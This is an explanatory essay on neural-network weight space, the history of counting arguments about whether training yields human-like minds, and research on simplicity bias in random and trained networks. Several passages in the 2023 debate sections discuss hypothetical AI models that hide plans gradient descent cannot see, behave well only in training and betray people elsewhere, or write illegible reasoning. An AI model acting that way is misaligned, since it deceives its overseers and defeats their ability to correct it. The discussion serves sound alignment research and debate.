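# The space of possible neural network weights, and whether training reliably selects human-like intelligence

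## Weights, training and the argument in outline

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The set of all possible settings of the weights is the network's weight space. This space has one dimension per weight, so each setting is a single point in it. Almost all of these points give networks that compute nothing useful, and a tiny fraction give fluent language models. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, infer from this that training may produce a model whose output reads like human writing but whose intelligence is quite unlike a human's. Critics reply that training is nothing like drawing a point at random, that "almost all" depends on an arbitrary choice of how to measure the space, and that training on human text pushes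 a model towards human concepts.

### From weights to text

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Stephen Wolfram describes what each neuron does in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* It multiplies each input by the weight of the connection it came through, adds up the results, adds an adjustable number called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. A common function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With this function, a neuron with inputs 0.5 and 2, weights 1 and −0.2, and a bias of 0.3 has a total of 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.4, so it outputs 0.4. If the second weight were −0.5, the total would be −0.2 and the neuron would output 0. Biases are usually counted as weights when measuring a model's size. Together with the architecture (which neurons connect to which, and what functions they apply), the weights determine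 what the network computes.

In a language model, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists pass through the model's layers, where a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from the positions before it. Finally, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A few lines of ordinary code pick a token according to those probabilities, append it to the text, and run the calculation again. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fitted all of this, including training, into 200 lines of Python that learn from 32,000 names, with each letter treated as a token. *Karpathy's MicroGPT*, by weihaoqu, explains the program in detail. The code is short and general, and whatever a model has learned about language is stored in its weights.

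The running example is Pythia-31M, a small model from the research group EleutherAI. It has 30,494,720 weights, according to its model card, *Pythia-31M*. About 25.8 million of them are in the tables that translate between tokens and lists of 256 numbers. The other 4.7 million make up its six layers.

### How training moves the weights

Training starts from random weights. At that point, as the blog post The Grey Matter's *Demystifying Model Space* illustrates, a question about why the sky is blue would get a string of stray letters and digits in reply. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, changes this by making the model predict human text. The number that pretraining lowers is the loss:

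L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ ln p_θ(s_t | s_1 … s_(t−1))

Here θ stands for all the weights, T for the number of tokens in the text, and s_t for the token at position t. The formula averages, over the text, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The loss would be ln 50,000, about 10.8, for a model that assigned equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000, and about 0.69 for a model that always assigned the correct token a probability of one half.

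There are crude ways to lower such a number. The blog Cold Takes, in its *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, describes local search with the example of Tic-Tac-Toe: begin with a random strategy, alter a few moves at random, keep the altered version if it beats the old one, and repeat. Gradient descent replaces the guessing with a calculation. For each batch of text, the training program works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and then moves every weight at once a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

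θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here ∇L is the list of those slopes, one per weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Practical training programs add refinements to this rule, but the principle is the same. Pythia-31M trained for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, roughly 300 billion tokens in all.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracks this process in Pythia models of 14 to 410 million weights. It compares five runs of each size that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. For about the first 16 steps, the models give every token in the vocabulary nearly equal probability. By step 256, they predict tokens roughly according to how common each one is, whatever the preceding text. They begin to use context only after that, and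 until about step 2,000 the runs grow less alike, even though the loss of each keeps falling.

Developers choose a large language model's architecture, data and training procedure, but its individual weights still come from training. Almost no developers ever look at the numbers, according to *Why does gradient descent matter?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) examines a possible small exception, a claim by four MIT researchers that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra can read a network's raw numbers, repair them, or write a working network from scratch without gradient descent. Maier finds the eight experiments uneven, because some cover thousands of trials while others rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems.

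Reinforcement training comes after pretraining. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a person, a second model that imitates people's ratings, or an automatic check scores them. The training program then slightly adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Chatbots such as ChatGPT get much of their manner from this stage, which Pythia-31M never went through. The Grey Matter points out that reinforcement training begins only once pretraining has brought the model to an interesting part of the space, and raises the concern that it may give the model a more presentable mask and leave what lies underneath unchanged.

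### The size of the space

EleutherAI's *pythia-31m* page provides Pythia-31M's weights in half precision, which uses 16 bits per weight and so allows each one 2 to the power of 16, or 65,536, different patterns. Rounded to 31 million weights, the model takes up 31 million × 16 = 496 million bits, so it has 2 to the power of 496 million possible settings. Multiplying the exponent by the base-10 logarithm of 2, about 0.301, converts this to roughly 10 to the power of 149 million, a number that would fill about 50,000 pages at 3,000 digits a page. Pretraining takes the model through 143,000 settings after the first. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model of 2020, the same calculation gives about 10 to the power of 843 billion possible settings.

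This is a count of settings, and there are far fewer distinct behaviours. If two neurons in the same layer swap places along with their connections, the weights change but the network computes the same function. A layer of 1,000 neurons can be ordered in about 10 to the power of 2,567 ways, so each behaviour recurs at a huge number of points. The count also treats every pattern of bits equally, whereas training starts from weights drawn from a narrow range around zero. Any claim about the share of weight space that produces a given behaviour therefore needs a stated probability distribution over the settings.

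### The six premises

The argument runs as follows, with its conclusion as the last item.

1. Weight space is vast.
2. Nearly all of it yields gibberish, meaning output that is not coherent language, whether random-looking or endlessly repetitive.
3. Training finds a region where the output is fluent.
4. Many different networks in that region would do equally well in training.
5. Reinforcement training rewards outputs and does not inspect what produces them.
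6. So training does not reliably select human-like intelligence.

Premise 1 is arithmetic. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence for premise 2. Song and colleagues took trained models, replaced the weights inside the layers with random numbers in 156 different ways, and tracked how the lists of numbers that represent tokens change from layer to layer. In most of the 156 networks, these lists drifted towards one of two extremes. At one, which they call collapse, the tokens within a document become almost indistinguishable from each other. At the other, noise, whole documents become almost indistinguishable from each other. Both extremes leave little information for a coherent sentence to depend on, though the study measured only the inner lists, not generated text. The random numbers also came from a few standard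 recipes, so the experiment tests places where training might begin rather than weight space as a whole. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) puts the chance of matching one particular trained model, Pythia-31M, by luck at about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. That figure treats weights as continuous, so it is not comparable with the count of 16-bit settings.

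Premise 3 has stronger support. The eight trained models that Song and colleagues examined came from four institutions and five families of architecture, and all settled in the same small region between collapse and noise. But these are finished models, so they cannot show how often training goes wrong. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question more directly with fifty pretraining runs, ten for each of five model sizes up to 410 million weights. Accuracy on standard tests was consistent from run to run at every size. Two runs stood out as failures, both at the largest size and with sudden spikes in the loss.

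The disputes concern premises 4 to 6. Premise 4 is plausible partly because equally good training runs can differ widely. When van der Wal and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of models that differed only in their seed, agreement settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement may come from guessing, since these are weak models that do no better than chance on the harder tests. Fehlauer and colleagues found that their smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had begun, while the larger ones slowly became more alike again. It remains open whether the variety shrinks as models grow, and whether it reflects different ways of working, since two networks can differ in many details and still work in the same way.

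Premise 5 comes close to describing how reinforcement training works. Two networks that write the same answers get the same reward, whatever happens inside them. Developers can also reward the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, but that text is output too. People disagree about what premise 5 implies. Reinforcement training adjusts weights that pretraining has already shaped, so someone who thinks pretraining produces human-like networks can accept the premise and still expect most of that likeness to remain.

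The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that nothing else in training favours the human-like networks among those that score equally well. Gradient descent might reach some solutions much more readily than others. The architecture might make some kinds of network far more common than others. Human text might be easiest to predict for a network that works somewhat like the people who wrote it. If any of these effects favours human-like networks strongly enough, 1 to 5 can all be true and 6 false. If the effects are weak or favour other networks, the conclusion stands.

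### Three senses of "human-like"

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, states the first half of the argument plainly in *AI is found, not designed*. She describes training as a search through all possible settings, most of which would not work as minds at all. Each step of gradient descent, she says, moves to a better fit with human data, "i.e. more and more like a human mind". It is easy to equate a better fit with a more human mind, but training measures how well the model's predictions match text that people wrote. Whether a better match also makes a mind more human depends on which likeness is meant.

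A model can be human-like in its output, if it writes fluently and stays on topic. It can be human-like in its inner computation, if it reaches answers by steps similar to those in a human brain. It can also be human-like in its character and motives, if it wants the sorts of things people want, for similar reasons.

Two networks can produce identical output through very different computations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example from outside language. An open-ended evolutionary search had produced a small network that draws a picture of a skull, and SGD, the version of gradient descent that uses random batches of data, trained a second network to draw exactly the same picture. The evolved network's internal structure was comparatively orderly, while that of the SGD network was what the paper calls fractured and entangled. The example does not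 show how often such differences occur in large language models.

A network can also resemble a brain internally without performing any task competently. According to a Russian-language news report, Press.lv's *Учёные сделали неожиданное открытие*, researchers at Johns Hopkins University showed pictures to untrained networks and found that convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, already responded in ways that resembled activity in human and primate brains. Without training, these networks could not have named the objects in the pictures. Enlarging untrained transformers, the type of network behind language models, barely increased their resemblance to the brain.

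A system that resembles people in its computation or its output may still have different goals. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the view of Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, that the brain has two interacting parts, a learning subsystem that can learn almost anything and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem that supplies goals and rewards. If Byrnes is right, a machine could share the learning subsystem with people, and much of the resulting computation, but have quite different goals because its rewards were different. The Grey Matter similarly argues that a model can get better at responding like a human without acquiring human values, just as an actor can deliver any lines without coming to believe them.

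People tend to read motives into fluent text. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats*, Adrian de Wynter of Microsoft and the University of York built a tiny working network out of goats in a strategy game's map editor. He did it to argue that much of the feeling of talking to someone comes from the chat window and the quick, smooth replies. He also examined 315 AI papers from mid-2024 to mid-2026 and found that 57 percent assumed from the outset that language models have human-like traits. De Wynter does not claim to know whether the models have such traits.

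Distinguishing the three senses changes what the argument has to prove. Under premise 3, training produces fluent output, so the conclusion has to be about computation or motives, and evidence about one may not settle the other. The claim of fluency is also limited to models that have only been pretrained. One hypothesis in the LessWrong discussion *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* is that reinforcement training leads models to use illegible text in their reasoning unless something counteracts it.

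## 1984 to 2023: From possible minds to possible weights

Before language models existed, philosophers and AI researchers described a vast space of possible minds in which human minds occupy a small region. Over about four decades, this idea became a claim about neural network weights, and its focus shifted from which minds could exist to which ones training will probably produce.

### Which minds could exist

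Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher then at the University of Sussex, published *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* in 1984. He thought people wasted effort arguing over whether a given animal or machine has a mind. Infants, adults, chimpanzees, mice and computers running different programs differ in many separate ways, and he wanted researchers to map those differences, including those of systems nobody had built yet. He rejected a single line between things with minds and things without, and he also rejected a smooth scale from one to the other because the space has many jumps. None of this required him to estimate how much of the space humans occupy.

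Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008) addressed how large the space of possible minds is. It depicted all human minds as one small dot in that space, an image that Karpathy took up again in a 2025 essay. Yudkowsky argued that people look varied to each other but share almost all of their brain design, and that an AI need not share any of it. He then considered only the minds that a trillion bits or fewer can specify, of which there are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion. A claim that all of these minds have some feature, or that none do, has that many chances to be false, so he advised against making such claims. A trillion bits would hold a network of 62.5 billion 16-bit weights, a little over a third of the size of GPT-3.

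The big number supports that advice well, since a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about "all minds", but it gives no information about how often a feature occurs. The map doesn't either. It seems to because it shows a small dot on a large page, but no one had defined what area on the page represents.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and by a final goal, something an agent wants for its own sake. A very capable AI might therefore care only about counting grains of sand or calculating digits of pi. Bostrom was arguing against people who expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what is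 good and then want it.

Something can be possible and still have almost no chance of happening. A fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row, but the probability is about one in 10^301. The orthogonality thesis is a claim about possibility, and it leaves open which combinations of intelligence and goals engineers will produce. Bostrom also suggested in the paper that simple goals would be easier to build into an AI than human-like ones, which is a claim about likelihood and needs its own support. He listed ways to predict what an AI would want. One was through inheritance, since an AI copied from a human brain might keep that person's motives. He had detailed brain emulation in mind, not a network that learns from human text. A decade later, people were arguing about a similar question, whether training on human text also passes on some human motives.

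### A plan drawn at random

Rob Bensinger, of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the random draw explicit in a 2023 essay on why he expects advanced AI to end in disaster. He imagined choosing at random among all the plans that could be written in an existing formal language and would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technical goal, such as inventing fast software copies of human brains. Shorter plans were more likely to be chosen. He expected that carrying out the chosen plan would, with very high probability, kill everyone.

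He reasoned that the filter checks only whether a plan succeeds. Most ways of succeeding at something so hard involve acquiring resources and removing obstacles, and people use resources and can be obstacles. A plan needs extra conditions to spare people, and few plans include them, so the argument does not require an AI that hates anyone.

Unlike Yudkowsky's map, Bensinger's thought experiment includes a rule for assigning probabilities. Such rules usually halve a plan's probability for each extra bit of length. If keeping people safe takes 100 more bits, the safe version of a plan would be about 10^-30 times as likely as the unsafe one. But the rule applies to written plans, while training produces network weights, so Bensinger's argument applies to real AI systems only if the plans they come up with resemble draws from his distribution.

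Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5 percent, disputed that link. He argued that SGD is nothing like picking at random from all the weights with a low loss. People also learned to plan through a search for what works, yet their plans do not look like random draws from the space of plans, so he counted the human case as evidence against Bensinger. He also doubted that a general intelligence could run on principles fundamentally different from the brain's. He argued that brains and language models both learn mostly by prediction, with some reward to direct the result.

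Pope had already objected to this picture of mind-space that spring, after Yudkowsky placed humanity in a tiny corner of it on a podcast. He pointed out that real data in spaces with many dimensions usually occupy a very small part of them. For example, a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2 to the power of 10,000 possible versions, and nearly all of them look like static. Photographs don't, because the process by which cameras produce images never goes near most of the space. Pope expected AI systems to occupy a small region of mind-space too, and one near ours, because they learn in similar ways to us from text that people wrote.

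The photograph point is correct but limited. We can infer very little from the size of a space about how far apart two things in it will be when similar processes made them. However, AI systems could cluster tightly in a different place from humans. The argument therefore relies on the shared learning principles and the shared data to bring AI systems close to humans, and the discussion under Bensinger's essay was largely about whether they can.

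One commenter there replied that SGD still samples at random from the low-loss weights, only with a preference for some of them, such as those in broad, connected regions. Pope answered that any training process fits this description if you choose the right preference, so anyone arguing for disaster has to specify the preference and how it differs from that of human learning. A commenter called dxu asked why the details mattered, since a preference different from ours would surely be unlikely to lead to the same kinds of plans. Pope replied that people differ in how they learn without having completely alien values, and that this is true even of split-brain patients, whose brains are organised quite differently. He also thought that networks pick up some human-like preferences from human data. His overall conclusion was much milder than his opening. He saw a small or moderate advantage for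 convergence between networks and brains, with unclear implications for alignment.

Another participant went further and called language models "extremely human", because they learn from basically the same data as people, with similar objectives. A critic replied that an ideal predictor, running on an impossibly powerful computer, could consider every program that might have produced its data and favour the shorter ones. It would have the same data and objective as a person, and better inference, but nobody should expect its internal workings to resemble a brain's. That seems a sound objection to inferring similar computation from similar training, although it leaves open what networks of realistic size learn. The defender of human-likeness also conceded that two agents with exactly the same model of the world could have different rewards and end up killing each other. On this view, training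 on human text helps because the text contains people's plans and value judgements as well as their knowledge.

### The exchange of September 2023

During a week of debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether governments should pause AI development, the argument moved from minds and plans to weights. Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, opposed a pause, partly because she thought alignment was going well. Belrose, who studied the insides of networks at EleutherAI, called AI systems "white boxes" because researchers can read and change every number in a network, which they cannot do with a child's brain. Gradient descent uses that access. If an AI were secretly planning to kill its users, she wrote, gradient descent would almost surely make the plan less likely, because it favours the simplest solution that performs well and such a plan does not help an AI earn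 good ratings.

If a small change to the weights does not change any of the model's outputs in training, the slope that gradient descent follows is zero in that direction, even if the change alters the model's plans. Gradient descent therefore does not penalise a hidden plan just because it can adjust every weight. Training removes the plan only if the plan makes the outputs worse or if the bias towards simple solutions is strong enough.

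In the comments, Belrose called Bostrom's thesis a motte-and-bailey, in which people defend a modest claim when challenged but rely on a bolder one the rest of the time. The modest claim is that any combination of intelligence and goals is possible, which she also found dubious. The bolder claim is that intelligence and goals will be uncorrelated in the systems people build. Her charge fits some uses of the thesis but not its wording, which says "in principle".

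RobertM, a commenter, denied that the thesis was a motte-and-bailey. He knew of no evidence that an AI's goals would be even remotely favourable to people except evidence from evolution, which he thought should not count because evolved goals depended on pressures that no AI will face. He then asked why anyone should believe, without a specific reason, that training will select from "an extremely tiny section of an enormously broad space".

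Arepo, another commenter, replied that this question makes the shift Belrose had complained about. Bostrom had denied that an intelligent mind must care about particular things, while RobertM was asking how likely it is to care about them. Arepo added that arguments from the size of a space would also support absurd conclusions, such as that animals on another planet could be any height, perhaps even a negative one. If intelligent animals on Earth show even a weak tendency towards sympathy for non-relatives, that is some evidence that intelligent minds in general tend towards it, even though Earth is a biased sample.

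A different participant brought weights into the debate by replying that the same argument would show that ChatGPT cannot exist. Weights that produce coherent grammar are also vastly outnumbered by those that don't. The commenter argued that training still finds them because it is an efficient search that quickly discards bad designs, rather than a random sample of the space. The commenter also thought that this search selects for good conduct along with ability, since "murderbots are not efficient translators". An AI aligned enough not to exterminate people might therefore arise naturally, but one that agrees with us almost perfectly, or that nobody can misuse, seemed nearly impossible to the commenter.

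This answers RobertM's question, because if a small target were enough to make success unlikely, fluent models would be unlikely too. But it shows only that training can hit small targets that the loss measures, and RobertM objected on this point. Developers can observe whether a model writes grammatically and adjust training accordingly, he said, but alignment concerns the model's internal representations, and nobody is selecting for those. That claim is premise 5 of the argument in outline.

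Belrose did not accept that goals are objects inside a network, and called them "somewhat useful fictions" for predicting behaviour. Developers can clearly steer what a model does in training, so the question for her was whether the good behaviour carries over to new situations, and she thought the evidence from language models was encouraging. Elsewhere in the thread, she responded similarly to the worry that training only teaches a model to play a nicer character, suggesting that internalising a goal means something like continuing to pursue it in new situations.

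Her version makes the question easier to test, but the rejoinder still applies. Two models can behave identically on everything in training and differ afterwards, whether or not anyone describes the difference in terms of goals. Gerald Monroe, another participant, proposed training a model to betray others in a game, then training it on new data and counting how many rounds it takes for the betrayal to disappear. Aleksi Maunu replied that, with the tools then available, researchers could not reliably tell a model that had become well-behaved everywhere from one that had learned to behave well only in that environment and would still betray people in others.

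Belrose also asked RobertM to stop calling mind-space "enormously broad". She asked what that could mean and how he had put a measure on the space that was not "totally arbitrary". She suggested that concepts and values might converge when systems train on similar data, as unrelated species sometimes evolve similar features. When RobertM asked her for the positive case, she said it was obvious because developers are trying hard to align these systems, and almost all the training data comes from humans and is full of human values and concepts.

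RobertM granted that concepts converge to some degree but thought values depend heavily on the pressures that produced them, as different species show. A commenter, bcforstadt, found this too vague. "Selection pressure" is a fact about a species' history, and it does not explain how a brain comes to value anything. To learn from the comparison, one would need to know how much the mechanisms in brains and AI systems differ, and how many different mechanisms could produce the same values. RobertM took the lack of such knowledge as a reason for pessimism, but it looks more like a reason for uncertainty, since it gives no grounds for expecting either success or failure.

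### Putting a measure on the space

A measure is a rule that gives each part of a space a share of the whole, and reasonable rules can give different shares. Suppose a square has sides between 0 and 2 metres long. If every length is equally likely, the chance that the sides are shorter than 1 metre is one half. If every area between 0 and 4 square metres is equally likely, the chance is one quarter. Choosing a measure for minds is harder, because there is no agreed list of coordinates for describing them. Human-like minds would be very rare among all programs but very common among minds that have written a novel.

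Belrose's objection therefore defeats any inference from "mind-space is enormous" to "a human-like mind is improbable". It doesn't affect Sloman's survey or the orthogonality thesis, which need only examples. It also doesn't support optimists, because without a measure nobody can say that human-like minds are common either, so RobertM was entitled to ask for a positive case.

Weights are easier to study than minds because everyone agrees on the coordinates, but what a typical random network looks like still depends on how its weights are drawn. In the 16-bit format that stores Pythia-31M, exactly half of the possible patterns represent numbers between −2 and 2. If every pattern is equally likely, the chance that all of the model's 30.5 million weights fall in that range is about one in 10 to the power of 9.2 million. By contrast, the methods developers use to set random starting weights put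 them all in that range practically every time.

The starting recipe is the better choice because training begins there. Once someone has chosen it, the claim that "nearly all weights yield gibberish" is definite enough to be true or false, so this part of the argument holds despite the objection. Scherlis and Belrose's later estimate for Pythia-31M shows how small the volume around a working model can be.

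What it supports is another matter. Take the fluent networks and divide them into those that are human-like in some stated sense, H, and the others, A. Let P be the probability that training ends in a region and vol the region's volume. Let t be P divided by vol, which is how much more often training ends in the region than its volume alone would suggest. Then

P(H) / P(A) = [vol(H) / vol(A)] × [t(H) / t(A)]

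Suppose the other fluent networks fill nine times as much volume as the human-like ones. If training selects fluent networks in proportion to their volume, the odds that a fluent model is human-like are 1 to 9, or a 10 percent chance. If training is 81 times as likely to produce a human-like network as another fluent network from the same volume, the odds become 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance.

A different measure would change both brackets, but the changes would cancel, because P depends only on what training does. Someone could in principle estimate P by training many models from different seeds and counting how many turn out human-like. We can therefore ask what training will probably produce even though mind-space has no natural measure. The counting is difficult because it requires a test for human-like computation or motives that goes beyond the outputs seen in training. Counting arguments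 about goals must justify the second bracket as well as the first. Belrose also criticised these arguments in 2023 for assuming an even draw.

Networks that produce gibberish do not appear in the formula, so the fraction of weight space they fill does not affect the odds between one kind of fluent network and another.

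## 2017 to 2025: Why random weights mostly compute simple functions

Machine learning researchers have studied a smaller version of this question for about a decade. Many different networks can fit the same set of labelled examples perfectly. Some of them generalise, meaning that they also give correct answers on new examples. The networks that don't generalise can compute vastly more functions, yet training usually ends with one that does. One explanation is that functions which generalise tend to be simple, and simple functions have an outsized share of weight space before training begins.

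### Networks that can memorise anything

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed how puzzling this success is. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes. Then they replaced each training label with a random class and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The new labels were unrelated to the pictures, so a network could get them right only by memorising them.

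| Network | Weights | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Guessing would score 10 percent on the test pictures. Memorising the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true ones. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger network matched 95.2 percent of the random labels. The networks in the table had none of the usual safeguards against memorising. Adding those safeguards raised the Inception network's score on true labels only to about 89 percent, so they can't be the main reason it generalises.

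Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can match any labels for n examples of d numbers each. The proof places the examples in order along a line and gives each one a neuron that is active for that example and all later ones, but outputs zero for earlier ones. The output weights can then be chosen one at a time, each correcting the answer for its own example without changing the earlier answers. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 100,000 + 2,352 = 102,352 weights, and the Inception network had sixteen times as many.

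So neither the number of weights nor a perfect training score explains why a network generalises. There are 10 to the power of 10,000 ways to assign ten classes to 10,000 test pictures, and nearly all of them label about a tenth of the pictures correctly. Networks trained on true labels do better than that, so the count alone can't predict how well a trained network will perform.

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) examined whether networks also memorise real data. According to *Memorization in image classification* (2026), that work found that networks often learn simple structure before they fit noise. The 2026 paper's own experiments show that networks that memorised the same random labels agree on the training examples but differ substantially on new ones. A perfect fit to the training data can therefore leave much of a network's behaviour on new examples undetermined,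 so when training on real data goes well, something other than the fit must determine that behaviour.

### From weights to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tried to explain why deep learning generalizes by studying how weights relate to functions. A function here is the complete list of answers a network gives, one for each possible input. The parameter-function map links each setting of the weights to the function it computes. Some functions are computed by far more settings than others. P(f) is the probability that a network computes the function f when its weights are drawn at random from a stated distribution, such as a bell curve around zero. It equals f's share of weight space under that distribution.

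Complex functions can have only a small share, because of a limit that Camargo and Louis had earlier derived with Kamaludin Dingle for a wide range of maps:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a K(f) + b)

K(f) is the descriptive complexity of f, roughly the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints f's list of answers. No procedure can calculate this length for every list, so researchers estimate it, for instance by how well a compression method shrinks the list. The constants a and b depend on the map and on the method of estimating complexity, but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit, so ten extra bits divide it by about a thousand.

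The limit holds because common functions can be described briefly. Anyone who knows the map can work out which functions are common and give them short code names, much as Morse code uses a single dot for the letter E. A function with probability P(f) needs a name of about log2(1/P(f)) bits, so one that turns up once in 1,024 draws needs ten. The map also has a short description, since it only involves reading in the weights and running the network on every input. Together, the name and the map's description identify the function, so a function that has no short description can't be common.

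The limit doesn't guarantee that any particular simple function is common, or even that the map is biased. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this and list conditions that a map has to meet, such as having many more inputs than outputs. Experiments are needed to test whether real networks have the bias.

### A network with seven inputs

Their clearest test used a network with seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 neurons, one binary output, and about 2,000 weights. Seven inputs can form 2^7 = 128 patterns. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so it can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions. The network can compute almost all of them. If random weights were equally likely to produce any function, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^-39, and repeated sampling would almost never produce the same one twice.

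Valle Pérez and colleagues instead drew the weights at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, in which the second most common item is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on:

P(r) = 1 / (r ln N)

Here r is a function's rank and N is the number of functions, 2^128. Since ln N is about 88.7, the formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1 percent. Even the millionth most common has a probability of about one in 90 million, roughly 4 × 10^30 times what it would be if all functions were equally likely.

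Ten billion draws are too few to measure the probabilities of functions much rarer than one in ten billion, so the rest of the curve is an extrapolation. If the law holds across the whole curve, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, and the 10^19 most common functions, about one in every 3 × 10^19, together have half of the total probability.

The common functions were all simple, as the limit requires. The function that answers 0 to every pattern is an extreme case of simplicity, whereas a typical string of 128 bits has no regularity that would shorten its description. The results changed little when the weights came from a bell curve instead of a uniform range, or when the width of the range changed. This is relevant to the objection that any measure on weight space is arbitrary, because several reasonable measures give almost the same result for this network.

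The bias offers an answer to the puzzle of random labels. True labels follow regularities in the pictures, so a fairly simple function can match them, and the weights that compute it fill a relatively large volume. Random labels require a complex function. Valle Pérez and colleagues supported this explanation with an inequality from learning theory:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

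In this inequality, m is the number of training examples and P(U) is the probability that random weights match all their labels. ε is the expected error rate on new examples, and δ is a small probability, chosen in advance, that the inequality fails. When random weights are more likely to fit the training data, the inequality guarantees a lower error rate.

For one network and 10,000 handwritten digits sorted into two groups, the inequality gave an upper limit of 13.4 percent on the error, and the real error was 2.3 percent. Working backwards from that limit gives a P(U) of about 10^-620. This is far larger than the probability of matching all 10,000 labels by tossing a coin for each digit, which is about 10^-3,010. On CIFAR-10, also sorted into two groups, the limit was 48.5 percent, barely better than guessing, while the real error was 32 percent.

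### Does training follow the same odds?

The inequality applies to training only if training reaches each function that fits the data with a probability roughly proportional to that function's share of weight space. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained a network with two layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 pictures, and stopped as soon as it made no errors on them. They then recorded its answers on 100 other pictures, and repeated the whole process a million times from different random starting weights.

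There are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible sets of answers to 100 such questions. Mingard and colleagues wanted to know how often random weights that fit all the training data would produce each set. Drawing random weights until some fit would take far too long, so they used a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that gives the exact probabilities for infinitely wide layers and a good approximation for wide ones.

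The two methods mostly produced the same sets of answers. The 913 sets they had in common made up 97.7 percent of the SGD results and 99.96 percent of the random draws. For these sets, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten, even though the average set has a probability of only about 10^-30. SGD made slightly more errors on the test pictures, averaging 1.88 percent against 1.61 percent for the random draws. Other architectures, datasets and versions of SGD gave broadly similar results, although the match was looser in some of them, including a test on film reviews.

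In the odds formula for human-like and other fluent networks, t stood for how much more often training ends in a region than its volume alone would suggest. Here, t is the same for all the common functions to within about a factor of ten. In these small classifiers, SGD is therefore quite similar to picking at random from all the weights with a low loss, which counts against Pope's reply to the argument in outline that the two are nothing alike. But the result also helps optimists, because even a random pick among the networks that fit the training data is likely to generalise. Other researchers have tested this idea as the volume hypothesis.

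The comparison treats two networks as computing the same function if they agree on the training pictures and the 100 test pictures, even if they would differ on other inputs. Without this grouping, almost no function would appear twice. But it would also hide differences that appear only in unusual situations. This limitation matters for alignment because RobertM and others were worried about such differences in 2023.

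SGD also has some effects of its own. Mingard and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser and batch size measurably shifts the probabilities. In the 2018 study, trained weights had a much narrower spread than the random weights used in the calculations, and using the narrower spread raised the guaranteed error above 50 percent. Valle Pérez and colleagues thought this might mean that SGD finds better solutions than random sampling would.

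### Weakening the bias

Simplicity and good generalisation might still go together because of some other property of these networks. A better test would weaken the bias towards simplicity and see whether generalisation suffers. To do this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, used neurons that apply tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of turning negative totals into zero. As the spread of the random starting weights (σ_w) grows, these networks enter a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs increase from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated answers.

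Mingard and colleagues returned to functions of seven inputs. The number of functions with a complexity of K bits grows as 2^K, while at σ_w = 1 the probability of each individual function falls as roughly 2^−K. These effects cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity.

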